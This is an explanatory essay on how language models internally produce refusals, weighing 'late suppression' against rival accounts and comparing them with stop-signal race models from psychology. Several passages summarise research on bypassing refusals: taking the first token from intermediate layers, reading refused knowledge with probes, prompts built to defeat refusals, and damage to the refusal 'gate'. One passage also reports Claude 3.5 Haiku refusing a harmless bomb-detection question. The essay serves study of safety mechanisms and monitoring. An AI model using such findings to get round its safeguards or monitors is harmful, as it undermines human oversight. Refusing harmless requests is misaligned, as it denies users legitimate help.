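# Late suppression as an explanation of refusals and other safety behaviour in language models

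## What it would mean for a refusal to be a suppressed answer

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. What happens inside a model when it declines is an open question. Under the late suppression hypothesis, the model first forms the harmful answer and then stops it from reaching the output. This resembles psychologists' race models of stopping an action, in which a "go" process and a "stop" process run side by side and the first to finish determines whether the action occurs. Under rival hypotheses, the harmful answer never forms, or it forms but loses to a stronger candidate without being suppressed.

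Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia. It declines to write one for cleaning with both together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this refusal. The model's refusals usually begin "I apologize", so the researchers traced the word "I" back to the internal activity that had promoted it. Once that "I" appears, a refusal is almost certain. The middle of the network may already have held the beginnings of an advertisement, which something nearer the output then blocked, or it may never have held one.

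### How a model arrives at its first word

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (34 of them in the small open model Gemma 3 4B, 40 in Llama 2 13B). Each token position keeps one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, while the MLP module (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the arithmetic. In slightly simplified notation, the vector after layer ℓ is

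$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is what attention adds and $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds. At the top of the stack, the output step scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a direction $u_w$ that belongs to that token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of token *w* in a model with *L* layers is

$$z_w = u_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_w \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

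A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process runs again for the next one. Because the score is a sum, each module raises or lowers each token's score by a definite amount. "Blocking an answer" can therefore mean, fairly exactly, that late modules lower the scores of the tokens that would have begun it.

A base model has learned only to continue text from an enormous corpus, with no training in refusal. Developers then train it further. OLMo 3 7B, for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample replies), then direct preference optimisation (learning to favour the better of two replies), then reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Orgad, Wei and colleagues compared training checkpoints of this open model in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). For safety, the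 sample replies include refusals to harmful requests, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides into a refusal statement and a rationale. All this training is based on the model's text. It makes a refusal more likely after a harmful request but does not specify how the layers produce it, so the question needs evidence from inside the network.

The resulting refusals can be very uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." This uniformity lets researchers use one opening token as a proxy for the whole refusal. The proxy is less reliable for newer models, which vary their wording more and give reasons.

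### Two meanings of "late"

In "late suppression", "late" means in the later layers, during the production of a single token. But a refusal can also come late in the text, after the model has already written a good deal. A small grid shows the difference. Each column is one token position, and the computation runs from the bottom of a column to the top before the next column starts.

| | Just before word 1 of the reply | Just before word 20 | Just before word 200 |
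|---|---|---|---|
| **Final layers** | Late suppression: these layers block the answer | These layers settle word 20 | These layers settle word 200 |
| **Middle layers** | Late suppression: the answer is already present | Processing of the request and 19 words | Processing of the request and 199 words |
| **Early layers** | The request comes in | The request and 19 words come in | The request and 199 words come in |

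Late suppression is a claim about what happens across a model's layers at a single token position. Work on shallow safety alignment, the finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, compares different token positions, so neither kind of result can substitute for the other. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in one distilled reasoning model (a model that writes out its working before it replies), the first sentence of the working largely determined whether a refusal would follow. That sentence comes early in the response, but the finding is compatible with the refusal arising at any layer.

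In the opposite case, the model starts to reply and then breaks off. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request about a weapon. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to respond, then stopped at the start of its next sentence with "However". Their analysis indicates that the model had not put the disguised word together internally until it had written the word out. The model detected the harm late, so there was no harmful plan to suppress at the first token, even though the break resembles late suppression.

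*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which did much to shape the idea of late suppression, also mixes the two meanings. The researchers took the first token of a reply from an intermediate layer instead of the last one, and often obtained harmful content that the full model would have withheld. They concluded that such content sits in earlier layers while safeguards act in later ones. But the full model generated the rest of the reply from that changed opening, so the harmful content may have formed at later token positions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later layers affect the first token, but much weaker evidence about what else the middle layers contained at that moment.

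Researchers can measure at more than one token position before the reply starts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes measurements at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measure immediately before the first visible token of the answer, which in a reasoning model comes after all the working. Two studies that both report on "layer 15" may therefore be describing different token positions.

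### Three accounts of a refusal

Under late suppression, when the model is about to produce the first word of its reply to the bleach-and-ammonia request, its middle layers already contain a partly formed advertisement. Applying the output step to the vector there would give a high score to a word that might open an advertisement, and the vector might also contain traces of a slogan planned for later in the reply. Later layers then add vectors that lower the scores of such opening words.

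Early diversion is the hypothesis that recognising harm redirects the computation before any such answer forms. On this hypothesis, the middle layers would contain the two chemicals, the danger and the beginnings of a refusal, but no advertisement. The wiring that Lindsey and colleagues describe is consistent with this. They break the model's activity into "features", patterns that respond to an identifiable concept. Features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which feed into refusal features deeper in the network. However, a diagram traced backwards from "I" shows what raised the score of "I", so it would probably not show an advertisement that lost out. Early recognition of harm does not settle the question either, because it does not guarantee a refusal. Of 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 produced a clear danger signal at layer 20 and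 still ended in a harmful answer.

Response selection is a simpler possibility. Several openings gather support and the refusal gathers the most, but nothing actively inhibits the others. The middle layers would contain both an advertisement and a refusal, and the advertisement's score might keep rising to the end. Lindsey and colleagues saw something like this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport a made-up person plays. One pathway pushed towards naming a sport, but a parallel pathway leading to "I apologize" was stronger. That refusal came from a lack of knowledge, though, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLP modules push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while attention shifts the balance according to content. This resembles selection, but the measurement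 covers only the push towards refusal and does not show what happens to the competing answer.

The model's output cannot separate late suppression from response selection, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. For a refusal token *r* and an answer token *a*,

$$\frac{p_r}{p_a} = e^{\,z_r - z_a}$$

Lowering the answer's score by 5 and raising the refusal's score by 5 both multiply the odds of refusal by about 148. Telling them apart requires checking whether the answer's own score falls between the middle layers and the top. Early diversion is easier to test in principle, because it is the only account in which the middle layers never contain an answer. Each account could also be right about some refusals, and a single module might well raise one score while lowering another.

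### A topic, a stored fact and a prepared answer

Much then depends on what counts as finding an answer in the middle layers, and three different things can look like one.

The first is the topic of the request. Claude 3.5 Haiku could hardly separate the dangerous mixture from its two acceptable ingredients without representing something like "toxic gas". All three accounts predict that. A model can also use a concept that isn't a candidate for the next word. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives Gemma 3 4B the opening "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and reads words out of its intermediate layers. "Spiders" ranks first at layers 22 to 24, although the expected continuation is "eight" and "legs". The article also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the model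 used the concept as an intermediate step towards its answer. A word like "poison" in the middle of a refusal may similarly be a step towards the refusal.

Sometimes the topic of a request seems to be enough to trigger a refusal. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, analysed a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for "bomb" were active but none specific to making a bomb. When they changed the request to a harmless one about detecting a bomb, the model still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one. It is hard to see what harmful answer the model could have been suppressing in that case.

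A model's internal state can carry stored knowledge about a subject as well as the topic of the prompt. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, had models read the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, an occupation or some other entity. They trained probes, simple predictors that take the model's internal state as input, to predict what the model would say about that entity in answer to questions it normally refuses, such as the average IQ of an occupation. The target was the answer the model gave once the researchers had got past the refusal, whether or not it was true. For occupations, the correlations between predictions and answers in Gemma 2 9B were mostly around 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9. The sentence contains no request, so the model had no answer to prepare or suppress. Information that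 a probe can read during a refusal might likewise be stored knowledge rather than a suppressed answer.

A prepared answer is more specific than either. It is a state, at the position where the next token is due, that would lead the model to start giving the answer if later layers didn't change it. Lindsey and colleagues draw a related distinction between features for a concept, such as "Texas", and features that promote an output, such as "say Austin". Late suppression requires something of the second kind. A state that only promotes "Sure" is not enough, because the word is harmless and could open almost any reply. Harmful content planned ahead would be better evidence. Models can plan ahead. In about half of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues investigated, the model had candidate rhymes active before it began the line they would end.

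In an experiment by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Circuits Updates*, a model still knew the right answer but often did not prepare to give it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it got every one right. When a statement that the user meant harm came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The knowledge was intact, since a feature marking the correct option was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) that normally carry the chosen option forward often failed to favour the right one, because activity linked to refusal had interfered with them. If the model had selected the right option and a late layer had then flipped it, these heads would still have favoured it. Damping one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The score is also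 evidence against a late flip, since reliable flipping would have driven accuracy towards zero, and 48.1% is about what guessing gives. This is probably the most direct test of late suppression so far, and its result counts against that explanation. However, the result is preliminary and comes from one older model, and the behaviour tested was giving wrong answers, which may not work like an open refusal.

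### What hangs on the difference

If a refusal is a blocked answer, the model has already computed the answer. Further training or a change to the network that damaged the block might release the answer immediately, but a monitor reading the middle layers might detect it even when the output text is harmless. Under early diversion, the model never begins to compute the answer, so the monitor would find recognition of harm but no answer, and damaging the refusal would help an attacker only if the model then computed one. Under response selection, the risk depends on the margin between candidate responses, and a small change could be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

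How easily a refusal fails does not by itself show which account is right. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate that safety training builds while leaving the underlying capabilities unchanged. That gate could act after the answer has formed or before it has started to form, and either way the model still has the knowledge needed to write the answer.

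## How psychologists model the stopping of an action

In a stop-signal task, arrows appear on a screen one at a time, and a volunteer presses the matching left or right key as fast as possible. On about a quarter of the trials, a second signal, such as a tone or a cross, follows the arrow and means "don't press". The experimenter varies the stop-signal delay, which is the time between the arrow and the second signal. People usually manage to hold back when the delay is short, but they usually press anyway when it is long.

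Margaret Vince published the first such experiment in 1948, though the method stayed rare until the 1980s. Researchers have since used it to study key presses, hand squeezes, typing, speech and eye movements, in monkeys and rodents as well as people. When someone fails to stop, researchers can time the key press, but a successful stop produces no response to time, so they have to use a model to estimate the speed of stopping.

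### A race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan supplied that model in 1984. In their race, the arrow starts the go process and the stop signal starts the stop process. Let $T_{go}$ be the time from the arrow to the press, $t_d$ the stop-signal delay, and $T_{stop}$ the time the stop process needs once the stop signal has appeared. The response escapes when the go process finishes first:

$$T_{go} < t_d + T_{stop}$$

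$T_{stop}$ is the stop-signal reaction time, or SSRT. Suppose a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and SSRT is always 200 ms. If the stop signal appears 300 ms after the arrow, the stop process finishes 500 ms after the arrow. The go process has already finished by then on half of the stop-signal trials, so the person responds on those trials despite the signal.

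| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes (after the arrow) | Responses that escape | Mean reaction time of escaped responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% | 347 ms |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% | 471 ms |

The last column is itself a prediction. Escaped responses are the fast ones, because the stop process would have cancelled the slow ones, so their average should be below the 500 ms of ordinary trials, and furthest below it at the shortest delays. *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues, 2014) describes how real data usually show this pattern.

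The escape rate alone is a poor measure of how well somebody stops, because it also depends on how fast they respond. If the same person slowed to an average response time of 600 ms, only 16% of responses would escape at the 300 ms delay, even though the stop process would be no faster. If they responded at their original speed but had an SSRT of 300 ms, 84% would escape at the same delay.

SSRT presumably varies from trial to trial as well. The general form of the model allows for this:

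$$P(\text{respond} \mid t_d) = \int_0^\infty f_{go}(t)\,\bigl[1 - F_{stop}(t - t_d)\bigr]\,dt$$

Here $f_{go}$ is the probability density of go times, and $F_{stop}(t - t_d)$ is the probability that the stop process has finished by time $t$. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible go time by the chance that the stop process has not finished by then, and adds up the results. If SSRT in the example had a standard deviation of 50 ms, the three escape rates would be about 19%, 50% and 81%, and the curve would be slightly flatter.

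The model describes when the stop and go processes finish, but not what the stop process does to the go process when it wins. In 2014, Logan and colleagues extended the model to tasks with several possible responses by giving each response its own process in the race and adding stopping as one more. They deliberately left open what the stop process does to the others when it wins.

### Estimating a time that nobody can observe

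An experimenter can recover SSRT by working backwards through the example. The go times are known from ordinary trials, and 16% of responses still occurred at a delay of 200 ms. The fastest 16% of go times fall below 400 ms, so the stop process must have finished at about 400 ms. It started at 200 ms, so SSRT is 200 ms. The other two rows give the same result (500 − 300 and 600 − 400).

Researchers call this the integration method. It is the simplest method that 45 specialists recommend in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019). Their example has 200 go trials and a 45% escape rate, so the relevant go time is the 90th fastest. Subtracting the average delay from that time gives SSRT.

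Most experiments adjust the delay after each stop trial. A successful stop lengthens it, typically by 50 ms, and a failure shortens it, so that it settles where people fail to stop on about half of the stop trials. Researchers can then estimate SSRT more quickly by subtracting the mean delay from the mean go time (500 − 300 in the example). This is the most popular method, but a few very slow responses can raise the mean go time and distort the result. The guide also advises against estimating SSRT for anyone who responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials. By that standard, only the middle row of the table would be usable with real, noisy data.

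Both methods assume that the stop signal always starts the stop process. Sometimes it doesn't, perhaps because the person's attention has wandered. Suppose this happens on 10% of stop trials in the example. At the 300 ms delay, the person would respond on 55% of stop trials instead of 50%, and the integration method would give an SSRT of about 213 ms. The person would seem to stop more slowly, even though the stop process is just as fast when it starts.

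### Two kinds of independence

The calculation uses go times from trials without a stop signal. This is valid only if the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal appears, an assumption known as context independence. If the stop signal distracted people and slowed the go process by 50 ms, about 31% of responses would escape at the 300 ms delay. The experimenter, using the faster go times from ordinary trials, would find that 31% of them fall below 450 ms, subtract the 300 ms delay, and report an SSRT of 150 ms. The true value would still be 200 ms, so a distractible person would appear to stop unusually quickly.

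Stochastic independence is a separate assumption that, on any single trial, the speed of the go process is unrelated to the speed of the stop process. Drowsiness could violate it by slowing both. In the example with a standard deviation of 50 ms for SSRT, a correlation of 0.5 between the two processes would leave the estimate at the 50% point correct but invalidate any estimate of how much SSRT varies. Under independence, the variances of the two processes add up to 12,500 (100² + 50²), and this sum determines how gradually the escape rate rises with delay. With the correlation, the figure is 7,500. An experimenter who assumed independence would subtract the go variance of 10,000 and get an impossible SSRT variance of −2,500.

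Researchers usually check both assumptions by comparing reaction times. If both hold, failed stops should be faster on average than ordinary go responses. This check can miss large errors. In the example of the distracting stop signal, failed stops would average about 436 ms, well below 500 ms, so the data would pass even though the SSRT estimate was wrong by a quarter.

Even so, in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021), Bissett and colleagues found systematic violations of the independence assumption at short delays. These occurred with fast and slow responses, auditory and visual signals, and hand and eye movements. An early report of the project, *Systematic Violations of Independence in Models of Response Inhibition* (Bissett, Poldrack and Logan, 2019), drew on 820,440 trials from 614 people. Logan also co-authored the 1984 model. The violations were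 worst in selective stopping, where people must stop for one signal and ignore another. One proposed reason is that deciding which signal has appeared uses some of the same limited mental capacity as the go task, which slows the go process.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American project that follows children as they grow up, indicates how common the problem is in ordinary use. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (2021) reports that failed stops were faster on average than go responses (456 ms against 543 ms), as the model predicts, but that the order was reversed for 524 of 8,464 children (6.2%). The task's design may have contributed, because the stop signal shortened the time the go stimulus was visible. Defenders of the study replied that violations are hard to avoid in any version of the task and that the race model is fairly robust to them.

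*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023), however, reports no violations in four checks, including the one Bissett and colleagues used. Its go task was very simple, as participants saw an arrow and pressed the matching arrow key. Difficulty may well explain part of the disagreement. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), people compared numbers. Failed stops were 62 ms faster than go responses when the comparison was easiest, but only 21 ms faster when it was hardest, a gap that chance could explain. An SSRT from an easy task with moderate delays is therefore more trustworthy than one from a hard or selective task.

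When the check fails, it is not obvious which assumption is wrong. Most researchers have blamed context independence, but Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* that a failure of stochastic independence can produce the same pattern. They simulated a race in which the stop signal did not affect the go process, but part of each process's duration correlated at 0.9 with the other's. Failed stops were slower than go responses, especially at short delays, much as in the real data. They were also reluctant to give up context independence, because if the go process can change in any way when a stop signal appears, some race can be made to fit any set of results, and the model predicts nothing without further constraints.

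### How a response gets cut off

The independent race model predicts when stopping succeeds without describing how. Later models fill in the mechanism. Most of them represent the go process as a unit whose activation climbs, with some random jitter, until it reaches a threshold and triggers the response. A simplified version of the equation that Bompas, Campbell and Sumner (2020) set out in *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* is

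$$\tau\,\frac{da_{go}}{dt} = \mu_{go} - k\,a_{go} - \beta\,a_{stop} + \text{noise}$$

The activation $a_{go}$ rises with its input $\mu_{go}$, leaks away at a rate that depends on $k$, and falls when an active stop unit inhibits it with strength $\beta$. The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale.

There are two obvious ways to keep $a_{go}$ below its threshold. In the interactive race model, which Boucher and colleagues proposed in 2007, the stop unit switches on and the term $\beta a_{stop}$ lowers the go unit's activation. In the blocked-input model, from Logan and colleagues in 2015, stopping cuts the go unit's input, $\mu_{go}$, to zero, so its activation stops rising. The version that best matched recordings of brain cells combines the two. The stop signal first reactivates a unit that holds the eyes still, which inhibits the movement unit, and shortly afterwards it switches off the movement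 unit's input.

Boucher and colleagues fitted the interactive race model to data from two monkeys and found that detecting and registering the stop signal took up nearly all of SSRT. The stop unit then inhibited the go unit very briefly and very strongly. Because the two processes interact only at the end of SSRT, their finishing times are almost the same as if they never interacted, which explains why the 1984 model works as well as it does.

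Behaviour is a poor guide to the mechanism that stops an action. Bompas and colleagues note that the blocked-input model fits reaction times and escape rates about as well as the plain independent race, and so do rivals of similar complexity. A stop process can produce the same escape curve by suppressing the response, blocking its input or finishing before it, so the key presses alone don't show which occurred.

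Recordings from single brain cells narrow the options. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (Schall, 2013) reviews experiments in which macaque monkeys had to look at a target as soon as it appeared, but keep their eyes still if a stop signal was given. A saccade is a rapid jump of the eyes from one point to another. A cell counts as directly controlling a saccade only if it fires differently when the monkey makes the movement than when the monkey cancels it, and only if this difference appears before SSRT has elapsed, since by then the stopping is complete.

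Movement cells in two regions, the frontal eye field (in the cortex) and the superior colliculus (in the midbrain), met both. After the target appeared, their firing climbed towards a threshold, and the eyes moved if it got there. On trials where the monkey stopped successfully, the firing began to climb in the same way but fell back just before SSRT had elapsed. At longer stop-signal delays, the firing fell back later, after getting closer to the threshold. This is very direct evidence of a suppressed action, because the recordings show preparation for the movement starting and then ending before the eyes moved.

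Some cells that respond to the task fail the test. Purely visual cells in the frontal eye field fired when the stimulus appeared, and their firing did not differ between moving and stopping. In the supplementary eye field, a region long associated with eye movements, hardly any cells changed their firing before SSRT had elapsed. Verbruggen and Logan (2008), in *Response inhibition in the stop-signal paradigm*, suggest that such late activity relates to monitoring how the trial went, including errors and rewards.

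Schall also describes a more intrusive test, in which a puff of air to the eye makes a monkey blink. The blink briefly lifts the inhibition of the brainstem cells that drive saccades, so a partly prepared saccade can start early. Puffs more than about 70 ms after the stop signal rarely had this effect because the preparation was already collapsing, and the saccades that did emerge close to SSRT tended to fall short of the target.

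The recordings also raised a puzzle. Cells that shift the gaze and cells that hold it still inhibit each other, so it seems odd that they should behave like independent processes in a race. One possible explanation is that the inhibition is late and strong. Colonius and Diederich proposed another in 2018, the negative-dependence model. It keeps context independence but links the two finishing times as tightly as possible, so that the slower the go process is, the faster the stop process is. Mutual inhibition could plausibly produce such a link. But as Colonius acknowledges in the later paper, the model can't account for the violations at short delays, because, like the independent race, it predicts that failed stops will be faster than go responses.

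An interactive model may better explain why strong violations occur only at short delays. Bissett and colleagues simulated one in which the strength of the stop signal's effect varied from trial to trial. A weak stop can slow a response without cancelling it, and it has more time to do so when the delay is short. The simulation reproduced the pattern in the data, but it was preliminary, and nobody had fully formalised the model when Colonius and colleagues reviewed it. Physiological evidence has narrowed the range of possible models but has not identified the right one. In 2014 Logan and colleagues still counted several workable mechanisms that were hard to distinguish using either behavioural or neural data.

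### Stopping, withholding and getting ready to stop

Cancelling an action is different from simply not performing it. In a go/no-go task, a person might be told to press a key for the letter O and do nothing for the letter X. The letter is the only cue, with no separate stop signal arriving after a delay, so a person who recognises an X quickly may never begin to press. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* (2021) distinguishes action restraint, which means withholding a response, from action cancellation, which means stopping one already under way. Of the tests it covers, only the stop-signal task measures cancellation.

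*Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (2015) explains that, despite this distinction, a race between a go process and a stop process can describe both tasks, with the X starting the stop process in one and the tone starting it in the other. But the main result of a go/no-go task is how often people press when they shouldn't, so a good fit to a race model does not prove that a response was on its way.

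Practice may make the two tasks differ more. In go/no-go, the same letter always means "don't press", so people can learn the association and retrieve it from memory, with little deliberate control. Verbruggen and Logan call this automatic inhibition. It is less likely to develop in the stop-signal task, where each arrow usually requires a press and only occasionally comes with a stop signal.

People also prepare for stop signals they expect by slowing down before any signal has appeared, which gives them a better chance of stopping. Logan and colleagues model this as a higher threshold for the go process, so that each response needs more accumulated evidence. In the worked example, slowing from 500 to 600 ms cut the escape rate from 50% to 16% with no change in SSRT. Stopping can therefore improve entirely through decisions made before the trial began. Experimenters try to prevent this slowing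 by keeping stop signals rare, varying the delay and telling people not to wait.

It is less clear whether preparation also speeds up the stop process itself. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) found a shorter SSRT when stop signals were frequent. Bissett and colleagues had seen the same effect when comparing 40% with 20% stop trials, but it disappeared once they excluded participants whose results failed the independence check. The 2023 experiment passed its own checks, so the effect may be real, at least in simple tasks.

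### How much of SSRT is stopping?

Even an accurate SSRT may not measure self-control, which is what many clinical studies use it for. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, for example, tend to have longer SSRTs. Two lines of work, both involving Bompas and Sumner at Cardiff University, suggest that processes other than self-control take up much of that time.

One model starts from a reflex called saccadic inhibition. If something flashes on a screen while a person is about to move their eyes, saccades (rapid eye movements) go ahead as normal for the first 70 to 100 ms after the flash. Then very few occur, and after that the delayed ones catch up. This happens even when people know the flash is irrelevant and try to ignore it.

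A visual stop signal is also a flash, and Bompas and colleagues argued that it triggers the same reflex, which briefly delays the saccade and gives a slower, deliberate process time to cancel it. They ran three experiments in which the same people saw the same stimuli, with instructions sometimes to stop and sometimes to ignore the signal. They built a model that separates a brief automatic input from a sustained one that depends on the instructions. They fitted the model to simple saccades and "ignore" trials, and it then reproduced the stopping behaviour without further fitting.

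The blocked-input model transferred less well from stopping to ignoring a signal. When Bompas and colleagues gave it an "ignore" instruction, using parameters from one of the monkeys, it permanently lost 51% of the saccades that it should only have delayed. A model can evidently fit stopping data closely and still misrepresent what the stop signal does. The result applies most directly to eye movements and visual signals, and a tone used as a stop signal may work differently.

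The second line of work, published as a preprint in 2026, challenges SSRT as a measure of stopping time. A signal takes time to travel from the eye to the parts of the brain that decide, and any change in the decision takes more time to reach the muscles. The sum of these two delays is the visuomotor dead time. It is measured as the time from the stop signal until reaction times on stop trials first differ from those on go trials. The researchers measured it in seven existing datasets and in a new experiment with 37 people. For key presses in the new experiment, dead time averaged 192 ms and SSRT 266 ms, so more than two-thirds of the supposed stopping time was transmission delay. Differences in dead time also accounted for 40% of the variation in SSRT between people. The problem was much smaller for eye movements, where dead time made up 60 ms of the 174 ms SSRT and accounted for 7% of the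 variation.

This matters most where a drug or an illness might slow the senses or the muscles. People who have drunk alcohol have longer SSRTs, which researchers have generally interpreted as weaker inhibition. In one alcohol dataset that the 2026 work re-examined, dead time rose by about as much as SSRT. If other datasets show the same, a well-established finding about self-control would instead reflect slower senses and muscles.

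Researchers already accepted part of this criticism. The 2019 consensus guide describes SSRT as the total duration of a chain of processes that includes detecting the stop signal, and it recommends conspicuous signals for that reason. But this advice only addresses the signal's visibility, and a slow hand lengthens SSRT however bright the signal is. Dead time also explains only part of the effect of dimmer signals, which lengthened SSRT by 29 ms in one experiment. After the researchers subtracted dead time, 11 ms of that increase remained.

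The 2026 preprint proposes a replacement based on selective stopping. "Stop" and "ignore" signals at first disrupt responses equally, and then their effects diverge. The time between the first disruption and the divergence is the selective stopping delay, which excludes dead time. People stopped their eyes 92 ms faster than their hands when measured by SSRT, but 71 ms slower when measured by the selective stopping delay. The new measure needs a great many trials and includes the time people take to tell the two signals apart. It also came out slightly negative for seven people's key presses, which is impossible for a real delay.

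## Applying the race model to language models, and behavioural tests of inhibition

Nobody appears to have fitted a race model to a language model's refusals. Papers on refusal use the vocabulary of inhibition, and some contain equations in which refusal competes with compliance, but none estimates how long a stop process takes. For now, the race model is only an analogy for refusal, and some parts of it fit much better than others.

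In the bleach-and-ammonia request, the go process would be whatever raises, layer by layer, the score of a word that opens the advertisement. The stop process would start with harm recognition and end with modules that lower that word's score. The threshold would be the score the word needs to beat every other word at the final layer, and the finishing time would be the layer at which the outcome is settled.

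Some evidence supports treating depth as time. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the output step at every layer of 18 base models and compared the right answer with a wrong one. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. Adding layer-by-layer measures like this one to the final layer's probabilities improved predictions of human behaviour, including response times. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that the depth at which a model resolves a word predicts how long people take to read it.

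Refusals may be too uniform for a race model to help much. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tracked the rank of the word "sorry" through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B in 17 refusals. The word never ranked first before layer 22, and it ranked first in all 17 by layer 23. A race model's predictions depend on the spread of finishing times, and here there is hardly any. The paper also notes that the ranking doesn't show where in the model the refusal was determined.

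### Where the comparison breaks down

In a stop-signal task, the key press happens as soon as the go process finishes. A language model instead runs all its layers in a fixed order before it outputs each token, so an answer that is ready at layer 15 comes out no sooner than one that is ready at layer 25.

However, there may be a deadline at an earlier layer. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, gave Gemma 2 9B sentences about someone who holds a fishing rod and sees a bank, then asked whether the bank was a financial institution. Adding unrelated sentences to the prompt made the model much less accurate. The model has to use the fishing rod to interpret "bank" before the words of the question attend to "bank", which they do mainly in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the fishing rod, five layers at a time, reduced accuracy only in roughly the first half of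 the network.

A disguised harmful request might get through in the same way, because the model works out the disguised word at too high a layer for the final token to use it. The stop signal would then come too late, but the stop process would miss a fixed deadline rather than lose to a faster go process. This is a guess, since Lepori and colleagues studied misread contexts, not refusals.

Human reaction times vary even when the stimulus doesn't. A language model given the same prompt computes essentially the same scores for its first token every time, and the randomness comes from sampling tokens. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes 100 replies to a single prompt designed to bypass refusals, in which three models each produced a mixture of refusals and compliance. Since the prompt was the same, the differences must have come from the sampled tokens.

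The timing of the stop signal also differs. A plainly harmful request contains its own stop signal, which the model has read before it starts to reply, so there is no delay from which to estimate SSRT. This is closer to a go/no-go task. It also resembles proactive inhibition, which is in place before any signal and which *The AL-Gaussian Distribution as the Descriptive Model for the Internal Proactive Inhibition* (2021) distinguishes from reactive stopping.

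A language model always produces a token, so it can't stop by producing nothing, as a person can. It can only give a different response. According to *On the relation between the (censored) shifted Wald and the Wiener distribution* (2015), most people doing a go/no-go task fall into a habit of pressing, because most signals call for it and the time limit hurries them. But the task could still be a choice between pressing and a second response that nobody can observe. In a model, the second response is the refusal, which can be observed.

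That makes another family of race models look natural. In the version that *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) describes, each alternative starts at a random distance from a threshold and approaches it at a random constant speed. The first to arrive wins, and none inhibits the others. This is response selection with finishing times. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) leaves out the finishing times as well and puts the raw tendency to refuse at

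$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

where $A$ is the pressure from alignment, $C$ is the model's competence, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the tendency responds to the gap. Softmax gives the same curve for two competing tokens, so the formula can't tell suppression from selection either.

### Measuring time in tokens

Token position is probably a better analogue of time than layer depth, because the number of tokens before a refusal varies, sampling supplies the randomness that the race model assumes, and the model can't take back a word it has written. The stop-signal delay becomes the number of tokens before the harm is recognisable, and SSRT becomes the number from that point until the model breaks off. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved rather like a typist stopping partway through a line when it wrote out a disguised word and then broke off at the start of its next sentence.

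The main assumption that fails when the race model is applied to language models is that the go and stop processes are independent. Each word the language model writes becomes input to both processes, so a reply already under way could strengthen the tendency to continue and, if the words are plainly harmful, the tendency to stop. Late suppression is also a claim about layers, so even a good estimate of SSRT in tokens would not test it.

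Diffusion language models come closer to a timed race. They fill in all the positions of a reply over a series of steps, so a word can become fixed earlier or later. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) adds up the probability of refusal words and, separately, of compliance words at each step. Its decoding rule fixes a refusal word once the refusal total passes a threshold and exceeds the compliance total by a set margin, provided a refusal word is among the top candidates. The rule has the two competitors and the finishing step of a race, but its purpose is to preserve refusals, and the paper doesn't fit it to what the models do without it.

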